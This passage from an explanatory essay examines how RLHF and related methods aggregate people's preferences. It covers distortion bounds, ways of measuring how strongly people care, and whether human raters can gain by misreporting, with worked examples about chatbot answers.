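
This is the Bradley–Terry formula again, with the same function σ, but applied to each person's own scores rather than one shared set. The number β sets how reliably people's choices match their preferences. When β is 0, they choose at random, and when it is very high, they almost always choose the answer they prefer.

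If β is 5, someone who prefers X by 0.1 chooses it 62% of the time, and someone who prefers it by 0.9 chooses it 99% of the time. People with weak preferences often choose the answer they like less, so their choices partly cancel out. In the opening example, X gets 38% of the choices when its supporters hardly care and 74% when they care a lot. The two populations no longer produce the same data, and the majority of choices is right in both cases.

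The correction is incomplete because the curve flattens, so strong preferences still count for too little. A utility gap of 1 is ten times a gap of 0.1, but it moves the probability only four times as far from 50%, by 49 percentage points instead of 12. Halpern and colleagues explain that the choice shares would reveal average utility only if the probability rose in a straight line with the gap.

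The model also assumes that people make mistakes because they don't care much, which is doubtful. People can be just as consistent about something trivial, such as an obvious spelling mistake. The model also uses the same β for everyone, so if some participants are more careful than others, their choices will be more consistent and the model will treat them as caring more.

### The smallest loss any rule can guarantee

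Even with unlimited participants, Gölz and colleagues prove that no rule can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

when each person makes one comparison and there are many options. For large β, this is about β/2.

In their proof, one valuable option is hidden among many ordinary ones. A minority gets a utility of 1 from the valuable option and 0 from the rest. Everyone else gets 0 from the valuable option and a small utility from each of the others. For example, suppose β is 4.6, the small utility is 0.1, and the minority is 18.7% of the population. The minority nearly always chooses the valuable option over an ordinary one, and the majority does so 39% of the time, so overall it wins half its comparisons. The ordinary options also win half their comparisons with each other, since everyone is indifferent among them.

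Every pairwise comparison therefore splits evenly, so no rule can identify the special option except by chance. That option has an average utility of 0.187, about 2.3 times the others' 0.081. Making the small utility smaller, and adjusting the minority to match, raises the ratio to the bound of 2.34.

When β is 4.6, people choose their least favorite answer over their favorite 1% of the time, and the bound is 2.34. Gölz and colleagues consider this quite reasonable for a worst case, though it guarantees only 43% of the best possible average. The bound is 1.08 when β is 1 and 5 when β is 10. The guarantee gets worse as participants choose more reliably, because perfectly reliable choices contain no information about how strongly people prefer one answer to another.

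Nash learning, which trains a model to hold its own against any rival, achieves exactly this bound. The proof replaces the curve with straight lines. Let L = 1/4, the slope of σ at 0, where it is steepest, and let ℓ = (σ(β) − 1/2)/β, its average slope between 0 and β. For any utilities u and v between 0 and 1,

σ(β(u − v)) − 1/2 ≤ β(Lu − ℓv).

By construction, the Nash policy wins at least half of its comparisons with any rival, including one that always gives the answer with the highest average utility. Averaging the inequality over participants therefore gives

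0 ≤ L × (average utility of the Nash policy) − ℓ × (highest average utility).

So the highest average is at most L/ℓ times what the Nash policy achieves, and L/ℓ is the bound above.

### Why standard RLHF can lose more

If nothing limits how far training can move the model, RLHF chooses the Borda winner. Gölz and colleagues show that its distortion is then at least about β for large β, which is twice the optimum, and at most on the order of β². This upper bound is still far better than the classical result for the Borda count because it doesn't depend on the number of options.

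In practice, developers also keep the model close to its starting point, which can make the loss much larger. Suppose β is 4.6 and participants compare three answers, X, Y and Z. For 96% of participants, X is worth 0.2, Y is worth 0 and Z is worth 1. For the other 4%, Y is worth 1 and X and Z are worth 0. Z is a polished answer by a human expert. It appears in nearly all the comparisons, but the model hardly ever writes anything like it.

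Against Z, X wins 4.4% of the time and Y wins 4.9%, because the 4% minority almost always choose Y. A reward model fitted mainly to these comparisons therefore scores Y above X. X would beat Y in 69% of direct comparisons, but there are too few of those to matter. Since training can't move the model far enough to produce Z, it pushes the model toward Y, which has an average utility of 0.04, instead of X, which has 0.19. Average utility is lower by a factor of 4.8 as a result. In a similar example with β at 10 and X worth 0.1 to the majority, a minority of only 2 in 10,000 is enough to cause a loss by a factor of about 500. Gölz and colleagues prove that the loss can grow exponentially with β.

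Nash learning avoids this because it compares the model with other models that must also stay close to the starting point, so the result depends on how X compares with Y.

RLHF's distortion also depends on how developers choose pairs, and it can be unlimited if they draw the two answers in a pair together instead of independently. This could also affect Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that ranks language models by fitting the same formula to users' comparisons, because it deliberately tests new and highly ranked models more often.

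The loss is exponential only when the answers people compare differ greatly from the answers the model gives before RLHF. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues focus on this mismatch in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, in a version of RLHF that limits how extreme rewards can be. They describe RLHF in their subtitle as "a decent utilitarian aligner", and one of them, Nika Haghtalab, also worked on the original result. The earlier examples don't show that ordinary RLHF usually fails this badly, but they do give developers a reason to collect comparisons between answers their model is likely to produce.

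### Guarantees for groups

Answers that are good on average for the whole population can still be bad for some groups. Chatbots with user accounts often know something about each user, so they can give different people different answers. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) use this personalization in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* to extend the optimal bound to every group on a list chosen in advance.

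If the groups don't overlap, a developer can run Nash learning separately on each. But a user who is a nurse, a parent and over 65 can't get three different policies at once. With a list of 20 groups, treating every combination as its own group would create over a million groups. Brodkey and colleagues' method instead keeps one lottery over answers for each group on the list. A user gets a weighted mixture of the lotteries for the groups they belong to, and their single comparison updates all of those lotteries.

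With enough data, every group's distortion is at most L/ℓ, the same bound as before, measured against the best single lottery for that group. Small groups need more participants overall, because fewer of the people sampled belong to them. The number of participants needed grows only slowly as groups are added to the list.

The guarantee improves when members of a group want similar things. Suppose members would average 0.90 if each received their own favorite answer and 0.85 if all received the best single answer for the group, a shortfall of 0.05. Apart from sampling error, the method loses at most (L/ℓ − 1) times the shortfall, or 0.067 when β is 4.6. That leaves an average of at least 0.783, so the distortion is at most 1.09 instead of 2.34. If everyone in the group has the same favorite and the model is allowed to give it, the distortion approaches 1.

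Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. They treated the ratings as utilities but gave the algorithm only one simulated comparison per person. Across six overlapping groups, the distortion for the worst-off group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning. In a second test, a language model playing different personas rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" The corresponding figures were 1.07 and 1.36.

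In these tests the simulated participants always chose the option they had rated higher, so β was infinite and the theory gave no guarantee. The losses were still modest, which suggests that worst cases may be rare. But every lottery had to stay fairly close to an even mixture of the options, which limits how badly any method can do. Serving the even mixture itself gave 1.12 in the coffee study.

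Giving groups different answers works when people care mainly about their own answers, as with coffee. It doesn't help the ten people in the address example who are in hiding. They gain nothing from a chatbot that refuses to help *them* find strangers if it still helps the other 90 do so.

### A second comparison

Suppose half of participants strongly prefer X and half strongly prefer Y. Asking each person for one comparison gives a 50–50 split, the same result as if everybody were indifferent. If each person answered twice, independently, indifferent people would repeat their first answer half the time. With β = 4.6, people with a utility gap of 1 would repeat it 98% of the time. Two answers from one person therefore contain information that two answers from different people don't, provided the developer records that they came from the same person.

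With extra comparisons, the lower bound by Gölz and colleagues still applies at least to rules under which an option that loses to every other option has at most a 1/m chance of winning. These rules include the Borda count and maximal lotteries. A rule that looked for patterns in each person's answers might do better.

Such a rule exists if people's preferences have enough structure. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026) represents each participant as an arrow of length 1 in a space of features, such as how cautious or detailed an answer is. An answer gives someone more utility the further it lies in the direction of their arrow. One comparison per person is then enough to find the option with the highest average utility, and two are enough to find how the arrows are distributed across the population.

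One comparison per person can be enough to find the average arrow. Suppose a person compared many randomly chosen pairs of answers, and we averaged the feature differences, each taken in the direction of the answer they chose. If the pairs cover all directions evenly, the result points the same way as that person's arrow. Its length is the same for everyone, as is the length of the arrows, so averaging over people gives the average arrow, even if each person answers only one of the questions.

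This is consistent with the opening example. Here, all the arrows are equally long, so someone with a weak preference between X and Y must have stronger preferences between other answers. The assumption that everyone cares equally overall supplies the information missing from the choices. That assumption fails for the people in hiding, whose arrows should be much longer than everyone else's.

The second comparison from each person is useful mainly when the aim is something other than the highest average utility. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer that gives everyone a utility of 2 with one that gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. The averages are equal, but a developer who dislikes polarizing answers would prefer the first. Identifying which answer is which takes more than one comparison per person, and two are enough under this kind of model.

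### Asking for the best of three

Another small change is to show people three answers and ask which is best. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) studies a probit model, in which people's utilities for the options jointly follow a bell curve. It proves that, under this model, choices between two options can't reveal which options the same people tend to like.

Suppose X, Y and Z have equal average utilities, and people split 50–50 between every pair. How much someone likes one option could be unrelated to how much they like the others, or anyone who likes X could like Y almost exactly as much. When people choose the best of all three, each option gets a third of the choices if their preferences are unrelated. If everyone likes X and Y almost equally, Z gets half and the other two get a quarter each.

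A developer choosing two default styles for a chatbot could use this information to avoid picking two that please the same people. But it isn't needed to find the option with the highest average utility in this model, because when differences in utility follow a bell curve, the option that most people prefer also has the higher average. The bell-curve assumption therefore excludes an intense minority like the one in the opening example. Even three-way choices determine the utilities only up to a common scale, and they don't show whether one person is better off than another overall.

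### Response times

A developer can also record how long people take to choose. In the drift-diffusion model, a standard account of decisions in psychology, evidence for one answer or the other builds up with random fluctuations until it reaches a threshold. The evidence builds up faster on average when the difference in utility between the answers is larger, so someone with a strong preference usually decides quickly.

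Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, turn each response time t into a weight w(t). They count it as positive if the person chose X and negative if they chose Y, then average over everyone. They prove that the expected result is exactly the population's average utility difference, however much people's preferences vary. For quick decisions,

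w(t) ≈ b/t − 1/b.

If b is 1, a decision made after 0.1 units of time has a weight of 9. The weight falls to 4 at 0.2 units and about 1 at 0.5 units, and slower decisions count for very little.

The method needs only one anonymous choice per person. The developer doesn't have to know b, because it can be inferred from how often people decide very quickly. When utilities depend linearly on known features of the answers, the method finds the best option as the number of participants grows. Its distortion therefore falls to 1, below the limit for rules that use only choices.

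However, the method works only if everyone has the same threshold. Someone whose threshold is twice as high takes two to four times as long on average to decide, even with the same preferences, so the method would underestimate how much they care. The formula also covers only the time spent deciding. When people compare two long chatbot answers, they would spend much of the recorded time reading, and reading speed is a poor measure of how much somebody cares. Echenique and colleagues discuss adjustments for both problems.

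*Time will tell* (2018) relies on weaker assumptions to infer which of two options people prefer. It assumes that people generally choose faster when their preference is stronger, but it doesn't assume a particular distribution of utilities. Random disturbances such as imprecise timing don't invalidate the inference if they are independent of people's preferences and don't systematically reverse that tendency. With longer texts, they might not be independent if, for example, people spend more time reading answers on subjects they care about.

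Echenique and colleagues tested their method on 13,793 choices by 98 people between a smaller payment today and a larger one later. They compared its estimate with the average of preferences estimated separately for each person, using a measure where 1 means the two point in exactly the same direction. The standard method leveled off at about 0.993 to 0.994, and adding response times raised the score to 0.998. The improvement was real but small, because the standard method was already close to 1. Participants also chose between simple amounts and dates, a task that is much easier to time than reading chatbot answers.

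### Asking for the strength directly

Whitfill and Slocum asked raters to state the strength of their preferences in dollars, instead of inferring it. Their theoretical argument uses two models and two prompts. The first model gives the better answer to a medical question, and the second gives the better answer to a request for a poem. Two developers agree about which answer is better each time, but one cares more about medicine and the other about poetry. Their comparisons are identical, so any training method that uses only comparisons has to choose the same model for both, and that model is wrong for one of them.

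Whitfill and Slocum's five raters named more than 25,000 amounts. To use them, Whitfill and Slocum changed DPO, a method that trains a model directly on comparisons, so that it fits the amounts instead of just wins and losses.

The most direct experiment used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, few enough for a rater to judge the models as a whole. The raters compared the answers, named amounts, and said which model they preferred overall. In 401 trials, training on the amounts favored the preferred model 90.3% of the time, against 83.3% for ordinary DPO. In the 48 trials where the two methods disagreed, training on amounts was right 44 times and DPO 16 times. These add up to more than 48 because both methods were counted as right when the rater had no preference between the models.

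This is good evidence that the amounts meant something to the people who gave them. But it may overstate the benefit, because someone who has just priced three improvements could add up the prices when judging the whole model.

Whitfill and Slocum also trained a small language model on the full set of amounts. On new pairs, it favored the better answer 51.6% of the time, about as often as a model trained with DPO (51.1%). When they weighted the pairs by how much raters would pay, the gap widened, with the model trained on amounts at 56.7% and the DPO model at 52.8%. The model trained on amounts did worse on pairs that differed mainly in style (55.6% against 66.7%), as one would expect if it had learned to prioritize important differences. On Arena-Hard, which compares a model's answers with GPT-4's, both models lost nearly every contest, but the model trained on amounts won 5.9% of the time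 and the DPO model 3.8%.

None of this settles how to compare one person's preferences with another's. Whitfill and Slocum state that they are trying to satisfy only the developer's preference and that they don't face a social choice problem. A developer who would pay $5 to fix a medical error and $1 to improve a poem is spending from one budget, so the two amounts are comparable. If the 60% and the 40% in the opening example named prices for X and Y instead, the developer would know how much each person would pay, but differences in wealth could still hide how much each cared.

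## Whether people can gain by misstating how strongly they care

When participants disagree about how a chatbot should behave, they have a reason to exaggerate how strongly they care. If the developer adds up their ratings, those who report stronger feelings get more influence. A rater who helps one developer put a price on better answers has little reason to lie.

### Exaggeration in the chatbot example

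Suppose the developer asks the 100 participants to rate the full answer (F), the cautious answer (C) and the refusal (R) from 0 to 100, then adds up the ratings without adjusting them and chooses the answer with the highest total. If everyone is honest, each of the 55 rates F at 100, C at 90 and R at 50, and each of the 45 rates F at 0, C at 40 and R at 60.

| What participants report | F | C | R | Winner |
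|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | 5,500 | 6,750 | 5,450 | C |
| 14 of the 55 give C 0 | 5,500 | 5,490 | 5,450 | F |
| 17 of the 45 give C 0 and R 100 | 5,500 | 6,070 | 6,130 | R |
| Everyone gives their favorite 100 and the rest 0 | 5,500 | 0 | 4,500 | F |

When 14 of the 55 lie about C, everyone in their group gains 10 units and each of the 45 loses 40. In the last row, F beats R by 5,500 to 4,500, which is the vote of 55 to 45 multiplied by 100, so the rating vote has become a majority vote.

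That row is somewhat reassuring for supporters of ratings, because if everyone exaggerates, the developer gets the result that rankings would have given. The result can be worse when some people exaggerate more than others. Just 17 insincere people are enough to make R win, even though it has the lowest total utility and would lose a majority vote against either of the other answers.

Rescaling everyone's ratings to the same range makes lying harder but doesn't prevent it. Participants can still misstate their rating of the middle option. For example, F wins if 24 of the 55 lower their rating of C from 80 to 0.

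The best lie also depends on what other people do. If the 55 are honest, the 45 can make R win by rating it 100 and C 0. But if the 55 have lowered R to 0, R can't win, and the same ratings from the 45 would make F win, the option the 45 like least. The 45 should then rate C highly instead.

### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

A rule is strategyproof if no participant can ever gain by misreporting. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, and the economist Mark Satterthwaite, in 1975, independently proved how little such a rule can do. Take any rule that picks a single winner from people's rankings without using chance. At least one of the following is true:

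- Someone can sometimes gain by misreporting.
- One person is a dictator, who always gets their favorite among the possible winners.
- No more than two options can ever win.

Gibbard's version also covers ratings and other kinds of ballot. If there are at least three possible winners and no dictator, some participant will sometimes have no ballot that is best whatever the others do. The 45 are in this position when they decide how to rate C.

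The result is closely related to Arrow's theorem. Given a strategyproof rule, one can build a group ranking by moving two options to the top of everyone's ballot, seeing which one wins, and repeating this for every pair. Because no one can gain by lying under such a rule, the group's order of two options can't depend on how people rank the others. The group ranking therefore satisfies independence along with Arrow's other conditions, so someone must be a dictator.

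So collecting only rankings doesn't stop people from lying. With honest rankings, the Borda count gives F 110 points, C 100 and R 90. If 11 of the 45 falsely rank C first, C wins with 111. This lie raises total utility, which is highest under C, so manipulation isn't always harmful. The theorem implies only that someone can gain by lying under some possible set of preferences, not that someone can in every vote.

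### Rules that use chance

Gibbard's *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* (1977) extended the result to rules that use rankings to set each option's probability of winning. He gave examples of strategyproof rules that he called unattractive. One draws a ballot at random and picks its first choice. Another draws two options at random and holds a majority vote between them. A third tosses a coin to choose between these two methods.

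He proved that every strategyproof rule of this kind is a lottery over rules, each of which either depends on only one person's input or can choose only between two fixed options. If there are at least three options and the rule must also never pick one that everyone ranks below another, it has to be a random dictatorship, in which each person has a fixed chance of deciding the outcome alone.

In the chatbot example, drawing a ballot gives F a 55% chance, R 45% and C none. Each of the 55 can expect 77.5 units and each of the 45 can expect 27. Choosing C for certain would give them 90 and 40, so all 100 participants would prefer it to the lottery. Drawing a pair of options gives C a one-in-three chance, but it can pick an option that everyone considers worse than another. For example, the clumsier copy of C would win if it were on the list and were drawn against R.

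Asking for ratings doesn't widen the choice of strategyproof rules that follow unanimous first choices. Aanund Hylland proved in an unpublished paper that, with at least three options, any such rule must be a random dictatorship, even if people report exact utilities. Bhaskar Dutta, Hans Peters and Arunava Sen (2005) give a simpler proof in *Strategy-proof Cardinal Decision Schemes*. They imagine 1,000 voters who each have a different favorite but all have the same second choice. A random dictatorship never picks that second choice, even if everyone likes it almost as much as their favorite.

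They also found exceptions when people can't notice differences in utility below some minimum size, as when utility is measured in whole numbers. But these exceptions also approach random dictatorship as the minimum shrinks.

### Why honest reporting tends to discard intensity

Incentive compatibility is a weaker requirement than strategyproofness, because honesty only has to be each person's best policy when everyone else is honest. Kikuchi and Koriyama (2022) explain in *The Winner-Take-All Dilemma* why even this weaker requirement conflicts with using strength of preference.

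Suppose there are two options, X and Y, and a participant's utility is higher by θ if X wins. Let p(r) be the chance that X wins if the participant reports a difference of r, averaged over what honest participants might report. The participant's expected utility is

u(Y) + θ × p(r).

A participant with a positive θ wants p(r) to be as large as possible, whether θ is 10 or 90. If reporting 90 gave X a better chance than reporting 10, someone with a true difference of 10 would gain by reporting 90. If it gave X a worse chance, someone with a true difference of 90 would gain by reporting 10. Honesty is therefore best for both only if p(90) = p(10). The same is true of any two positive reports and any two negative ones. On average, then, a participant's report can affect the result only by showing which option they prefer.

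Efficiency, by contrast, generally requires a rule to respond to how strongly people care. A rule is efficient if no other rule would raise somebody's expected utility without lowering anyone else's. Kikuchi and Koriyama show that an efficient rule must add up people's utility differences, with some fixed weight for each person. For example, if two people each gain 1 from X and a third loses some amount, then with equal weights X should win if the loss is 1.9 and lose if it is 2.1. Only a dictatorship is both efficient and incentive compatible, because the dictator's preference decides the outcome however strong it is.

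Exaggerating can leave everyone worse off. Suppose three people vote on a series of two-option questions. Each person is equally likely to favor either side of a question, and equally likely to have 1 or 10 units at stake. They gain their stake if their side wins and lose it otherwise. If everyone reports their stake honestly and the developer picks the side with the larger total, each person gains 3.25 units per question on average. But someone with 1 unit at stake wins 62.5% of the time by being honest and 81% of the time by claiming 10. If everyone always claims 10, the result is a majority vote, and the average gain falls to 2.75 units.

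*A General Impossibility Theorem on Pareto Efficiency and Bayesian Incentive Compatibility* (Kikuchi and Koriyama, 2023) extends the result to any number of options. It assumes that any combination of utilities is possible and allows people's preferences to be correlated. Unless one person has more than half of the total weight, everyone whose preferences count does at least as well by giving their best option the highest score and their worst option the lowest.

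With three or more options, an incentive-compatible rule can still use some information about intensity, such as whether C lies closer to a person's best option or to their worst, since that affects which gambles they would accept. But it can't give someone more influence for claiming that the whole range from best to worst matters more to them, which is what the ten people in hiding would need to convey.

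### An exception when stakes differ predictably

Azrieli, Jain and Kim (2025), in *Anonymous voting in a heterogeneous society*, found that reports of intensity can sometimes help. They studied votes on whether to make a change, under rules that treat everyone alike and make honesty each person's best choice if the others are honest. Some form of majority rule is always best with two voters, but with three or more, a rule that uses intensity can do better if some people usually have more at stake than others.

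In their example, two people each have an even chance of gaining 10 or losing 100 from the change, and a third has an even chance of gaining or losing 1. If only yes-or-no votes can be used, the best rule requires unanimity, because a single opponent might lose 100. All three approve one time in eight and together gain 21, so the average total gain is 21/8, or about 2.6.

With ratings, the rule can also approve the change when two people report a gain of 10 and the third reports a loss of 1. This happens another one time in eight and adds 19/8 to the average, raising it to 5. To stop the third person from claiming a loss of 100 instead, the rule also approves the change when all three report a loss of 100. Honest people would never produce those reports, but including this case means the change has a one in four chance of approval whatever the third person reports, so that person gains nothing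 by lying.

This doesn't contradict the two-option argument, because nobody's average influence depends on the strength they report. The ratings show who belongs to the high-stakes pair, which a rule that treats everyone alike couldn't take into account without them. However, the developer and the participants all have to know how likely each stake is. Azrieli and colleagues note that requiring full strategyproofness would rule out such mechanisms. A developer also seems unlikely to publish a rule that adopts a policy because everyone strongly objects to it.

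### One strategic labeler

In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) apply these ideas to training. Each of k labelers compares pairs of answers. The developer uses the comparisons to estimate how much each labeler values each feature of an answer, then combines the estimates into a policy.

Labelers can exaggerate how strongly they care even though they never give a number. The Bradley–Terry formula treats consistent choices as a sign of strong preferences, so a labeler can seem to care intensely by answering very consistently.

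Suppose nine labelers gain 1 unit from short answers and a tenth gains 1 from long ones. Only the long answers have headings, and nobody cares about headings. If everyone is honest, short answers win 9 to 1. But if the tenth labeler pretends to value headings at 10, long answers win 11 to 9. Kleine Buening and colleagues use a similar construction to prove that one strategic labeler can make the policy almost arbitrarily bad. Their proof applies to a method that estimates each labeler's rewards separately and adds them up. Standard RLHF instead pools everyone's comparisons, which limits one labeler's influence to their share of the data.

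They also prove that, with k labelers, any strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average utility in the worst case, or 1% with 100 labelers. The proof treats the method as a voting rule so that Gibbard's results apply. A method that always follows one labeler might choose an answer worth 1 to that person and nothing to the other 99, even when another answer is worth 1 to each of the others and only slightly less to that labeler. A method that can choose only between two fixed answers might have two that are worth almost nothing to everyone.

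### Medians

Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid this bound by adding assumptions and accepting a small incentive to lie. Their method estimates each labeler's weight for each feature, takes each feature's median weight, and chooses the policy that does best in the worst case that the remaining uncertainty allows. In the example, the median weight on headings is 0 and the median labeler prefers short answers, so the tenth labeler's lie has no effect.

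Medians resist exaggeration better than averages do. Suppose five people say how cautious a chatbot should be on a scale from 0 to 100, and their honest answers are 10, 20, 30, 70 and 90. The average is 44, and the person who wants 70 can raise it to 50 by saying 100. The median is 30, and the two people who want more caution than that can't raise it by giving higher numbers.

The method's guarantees depend on several conditions:

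- Each labeler's reward has to be a weighted sum of known features.
- The developer must be able to set the average level of each feature independently of the others. If headings came only with long answers, a labeler might lie about headings to affect length.
- Each labeler's comparisons have to be informative about every policy the training might produce, including bad ones, because a lie could lead to any of them.

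The possible gain from lying shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons per labeler, so halving the gain takes about four times as many comparisons. Part of the bound on lost utility shrinks at the same rate but grows in proportion to the number of labelers, so doubling the number of labelers requires about four times as many comparisons from each to keep that part constant.

A more basic problem is that the proof relies on the median weight being close to the average when there are many labelers. An intense minority can move the average without moving the median, as in the address case. The median gives no extra weight to that minority, whether its fear is real or exaggerated.

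### Voting on each choice separately

A method that Wojtowicz and colleagues published in August 2026 deliberately drops the strength of people's preferences. They summarize a model by its impact, meaning how much its choices shift each feature of its answers, on average, compared with choosing at random. If people's utilities are weighted sums of the features, a participant's gain from the model is

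(weight on feature 1 × shift in feature 1) + (weight on feature 2 × shift in feature 2) + …

The total shift comes from many separate choices between two answers, so the developer can hold a vote on each choice, using each participant's reported weights only to determine which answer they prefer. A participant's vote on one choice doesn't affect any other, and each choice has only two options, so it is always best for participants to report their weights honestly. Multiplying all their weights by ten wouldn't change any of their votes.

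A developer can settle each choice with any fixed rule that follows unanimous votes and never counts support for an answer against that answer. For example, it could require 95% support before the chatbot helps find a private person's address. A vote of 90 to 10 would then fail, protecting the people in hiding without asking how much they care. The developer has to set the threshold before seeing the votes, using its own judgment of what is at stake, so this protection depends on the developer anticipating the harm.

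Wojtowicz and colleagues focus mainly on a rule that gives each answer a probability equal to its share of the votes, which has the same average effect as a random dictatorship. They prove that its worst-case loss has no upper limit, because a few people may care intensely about something that most people mildly oppose. In data on kidney allocation, food distribution, trolley problems and chatbot responses, the rule lost only a limited share of the best achievable welfare. Some of the 2,387 people who judged chatbot responses would still have been worse off than with random answers, but that was also true under the rule that maximized total utility.

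They also show that ordinary RLHF approaches a strategyproof rule if raters always choose the answer they prefer and the model later faces the same mix of choices. This is consistent with the Borda count's weakness to lying because their result concerns a model that picks each answer about as often as raters did. It does not cover a developer who trains the model to favor the highest-scoring answer. The framework also assumes two answers per choice. If a chatbot could give F, C or R, voting on a randomly drawn pair would be Gibbard's second example, which picks F two-thirds of the time.

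### Payments

Payments can make honesty worthwhile while still taking into account how strongly people care. In the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, participants report what each option is worth to them in money, and anyone whose report changes the result pays an amount equal to the loss that change causes the others.

Suppose X is worth $3 to one person and $4 to another, and Y is worth $10 to a third. Y wins, and the third person pays $7. If Y were worth only $5 to that person, they could still win by claiming $10, but they would pay $7 for something worth $5 to them.

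*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes research that adapts this idea to training language models. It also covers methods for paying raters when nobody can check their answers. Output agreement pays two raters when they give the same answer, and the Bayesian truth serum pays more for answers that turn out to be more common than participants predicted. These payments can motivate careful work by raters who mainly want the money, but someone who mainly wants to change the chatbot may be willing to give up the bonus.

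Kleine Buening and colleagues think payments are often impractical. VCG would charge some participants for taking part, and wealth would affect how much people are willing to pay. VCG is also vulnerable to collusion. If the two supporters of X each claim $100, X wins by $200 to $10. Either claim alone would have been enough for X to win, so neither person pays anything.

Researchers also train neural networks to set outcomes and payments, penalizing the networks whenever a search during training finds that someone could gain by lying. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* warns that this search can miss profitable lies, so a mechanism that seems safe in training may fail against a participant who searches harder.

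A developer can instead reward honesty with influence. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) aims to adjust workers' weights over time so that honest feedback brings them more influence or payment in the long run. An earlier scheme of this kind, which Kleine Buening and colleagues discuss, is designed to identify the most accurate labeler. That makes sense for factual errors, but when supporters of F and R want different things, neither side is more accurate.

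### Vote budgets

Under a vote budget, including the kind used in quadratic voting, people who exaggerate how much they care about one question lose influence on others. In the example of three people with 1 or 10 units at stake, the developer could let each person claim 10 on only half of the questions. Anyone who claimed 10 on a trivial question would then have one fewer such claim for the important ones.

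Kikuchi and Koriyama's 2023 paper cites a theorem by Matthew Jackson and Hugo Sonnenschein that supports this approach. If people face many independent copies of the same decision, linking the copies can produce results close to those of any efficient rule. In the example, the average gain would approach 3.25.

Real ballots rarely meet those conditions, which require the developer to know how often people have a lot at stake and the questions to be similar and unrelated. The ten people in hiding may care about only one question, and far more than anyone else cares about any question. Participants can also withhold votes from questions that seem already decided, in which case how they vote partly reflects their predictions about other people.

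### How often people misreport

Theorems about strategic labelers show what lying could achieve, but not how common it is. The closest real-world evidence here concerns organized groups. Kikuchi and Koriyama point out that all but two American states give all their electoral votes to the statewide winner, which has been the dominant practice since the 1830s. In their model, this is full exaggeration, because a state whose voters split 51 to 49 casts its electoral votes as if they were unanimous. Raters who are paid by the task and know little about how a developer uses their answers have much less reason to exaggerate.

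Bad data doesn't necessarily mean that raters lied. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, examined two datasets and found that for 18.6% of prompts, removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's judgment of whether content was harmful. Average ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. They attribute such inconsistency to people who have no real opinion, form one on the spot or interpret the question differently. Removing these raters wouldn't remove people who misstate their views strategically, since they may be unusually consistent.

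A developer could measure exaggeration by telling a random half of participants that their ratings will help determine the chatbot's behavior, and the other half that the ratings are only for research. If the first group gave more extreme ratings, some of the difference might arise because that group took the task more seriously, so the developer could also check whether the group's ratings matched its choices between gambles.

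A result can withstand more exaggeration when its margin is wider. In the chatbot example, C still wins if 13 of the 55 give it 0. In the address case, if everyone rates honestly, the feature loses by 200 to 90 and the ten people in hiding are protected. But if two of the other 90 report a gain of 100 instead of 1, the feature wins by 288 to 200. If the ten also reported 100 each, ten of the others would have to exaggerate to outvote them.

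## Whether reasons and discussion can be manipulated

People can lie about how much they care by exaggerating their ratings. When they give reasons, they can also lie about what they believe. Whoever runs a discussion can change what participants believe before they answer.

### Lying about a premise

In the lock-picking example, the chatbot should comply if most people who ask have a good reason and the answer adds little to what burglars know. Mia thinks both conditions are met, Ben only the first, and Tess only the second. If they vote on each condition separately, both pass by two votes to one, and the chatbot complies even though Ben and Tess don't want it to.

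*Strategy-Proof Judgment Aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2007) studies a case with the same structure, in which a committee decides whether to grant tenure to an academic. By the same analysis, the first condition passes here however Tess votes, because Mia and Ben both accept it. They disagree about the second, so Tess's vote decides it.

| Tess's vote on "adds little for burglars" | First condition | Second condition | Chatbot |
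|---|---|---|---|
| Yes (her honest view) | Passes 2–1 | Passes 2–1 | Complies |
| No (a lie) | Passes 2–1 | Fails 1–2 | Refuses |

If Tess cares only about whether the chatbot complies, she gains by lying. Ben can likewise gain by lying about the first condition. For each of them, voting against both conditions is never worse than voting honestly and sometimes better. If both do this, the conditions fail and the chatbot refuses, just as it would after a direct vote on whether to comply. Dietrich and List prove that, in general, when people care only about the conclusion and vote accordingly, deciding by premises leads to the same conclusion as a direct vote.

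The damage shows in the reasons. The developer has now recorded that most people who ask lack a good reason, which only Tess believes, and that the answer would help burglars, which only Ben believes. A developer who applied those findings to other requests would be relying on two claims that the majority rejects.

Other rules don't solve the problem. Dietrich and List prove that a rule is safe from this kind of lie exactly when the group's judgment on each statement depends only on people's judgments on that statement, and extra support never turns acceptance into rejection. For statements connected like these, if such a rule also works for all consistent judgments, always gives a complete and consistent answer, and leaves every statement open to acceptance or rejection, then it is a dictatorship. Voting only on the conclusion is safe, but then the developer collects no reasons.

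Tess may have an opportunity to lie but no motive. If she cares only about the group getting each condition right, she does best by being honest, so deciding by premises is strategyproof for people like her. Dietrich and List suggest that people may care about premises because these set precedents. A developer could give people more reason to care by announcing that accepted premises will also govern other requests. Tess's lie might then stop the chatbot from helping trainee locksmiths, even though she may want it to help them.

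### Who chooses the questions

The outcome can also change without anyone lying. In an example from Dietrich, a three-member board votes two to one that there will not be inflation. The chair prefers the opposite answer, so the chair then asks the board whether the economy will grow and whether growth implies inflation. The first member says yes to both, the second agrees only that growth implies inflation, and the third agrees only that the economy will grow. Both statements pass by two to one, and together they imply inflation.

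A developer who wants the chatbot to explain lock-picking has the same power, and can ask about the two conditions instead of compliance. Publishing the questions wouldn't reveal the problem, because each one looks fair. Also asking participants about the conclusion would reveal it, because everyone could then see that the two results conflict.

### Persuasion during the discussion

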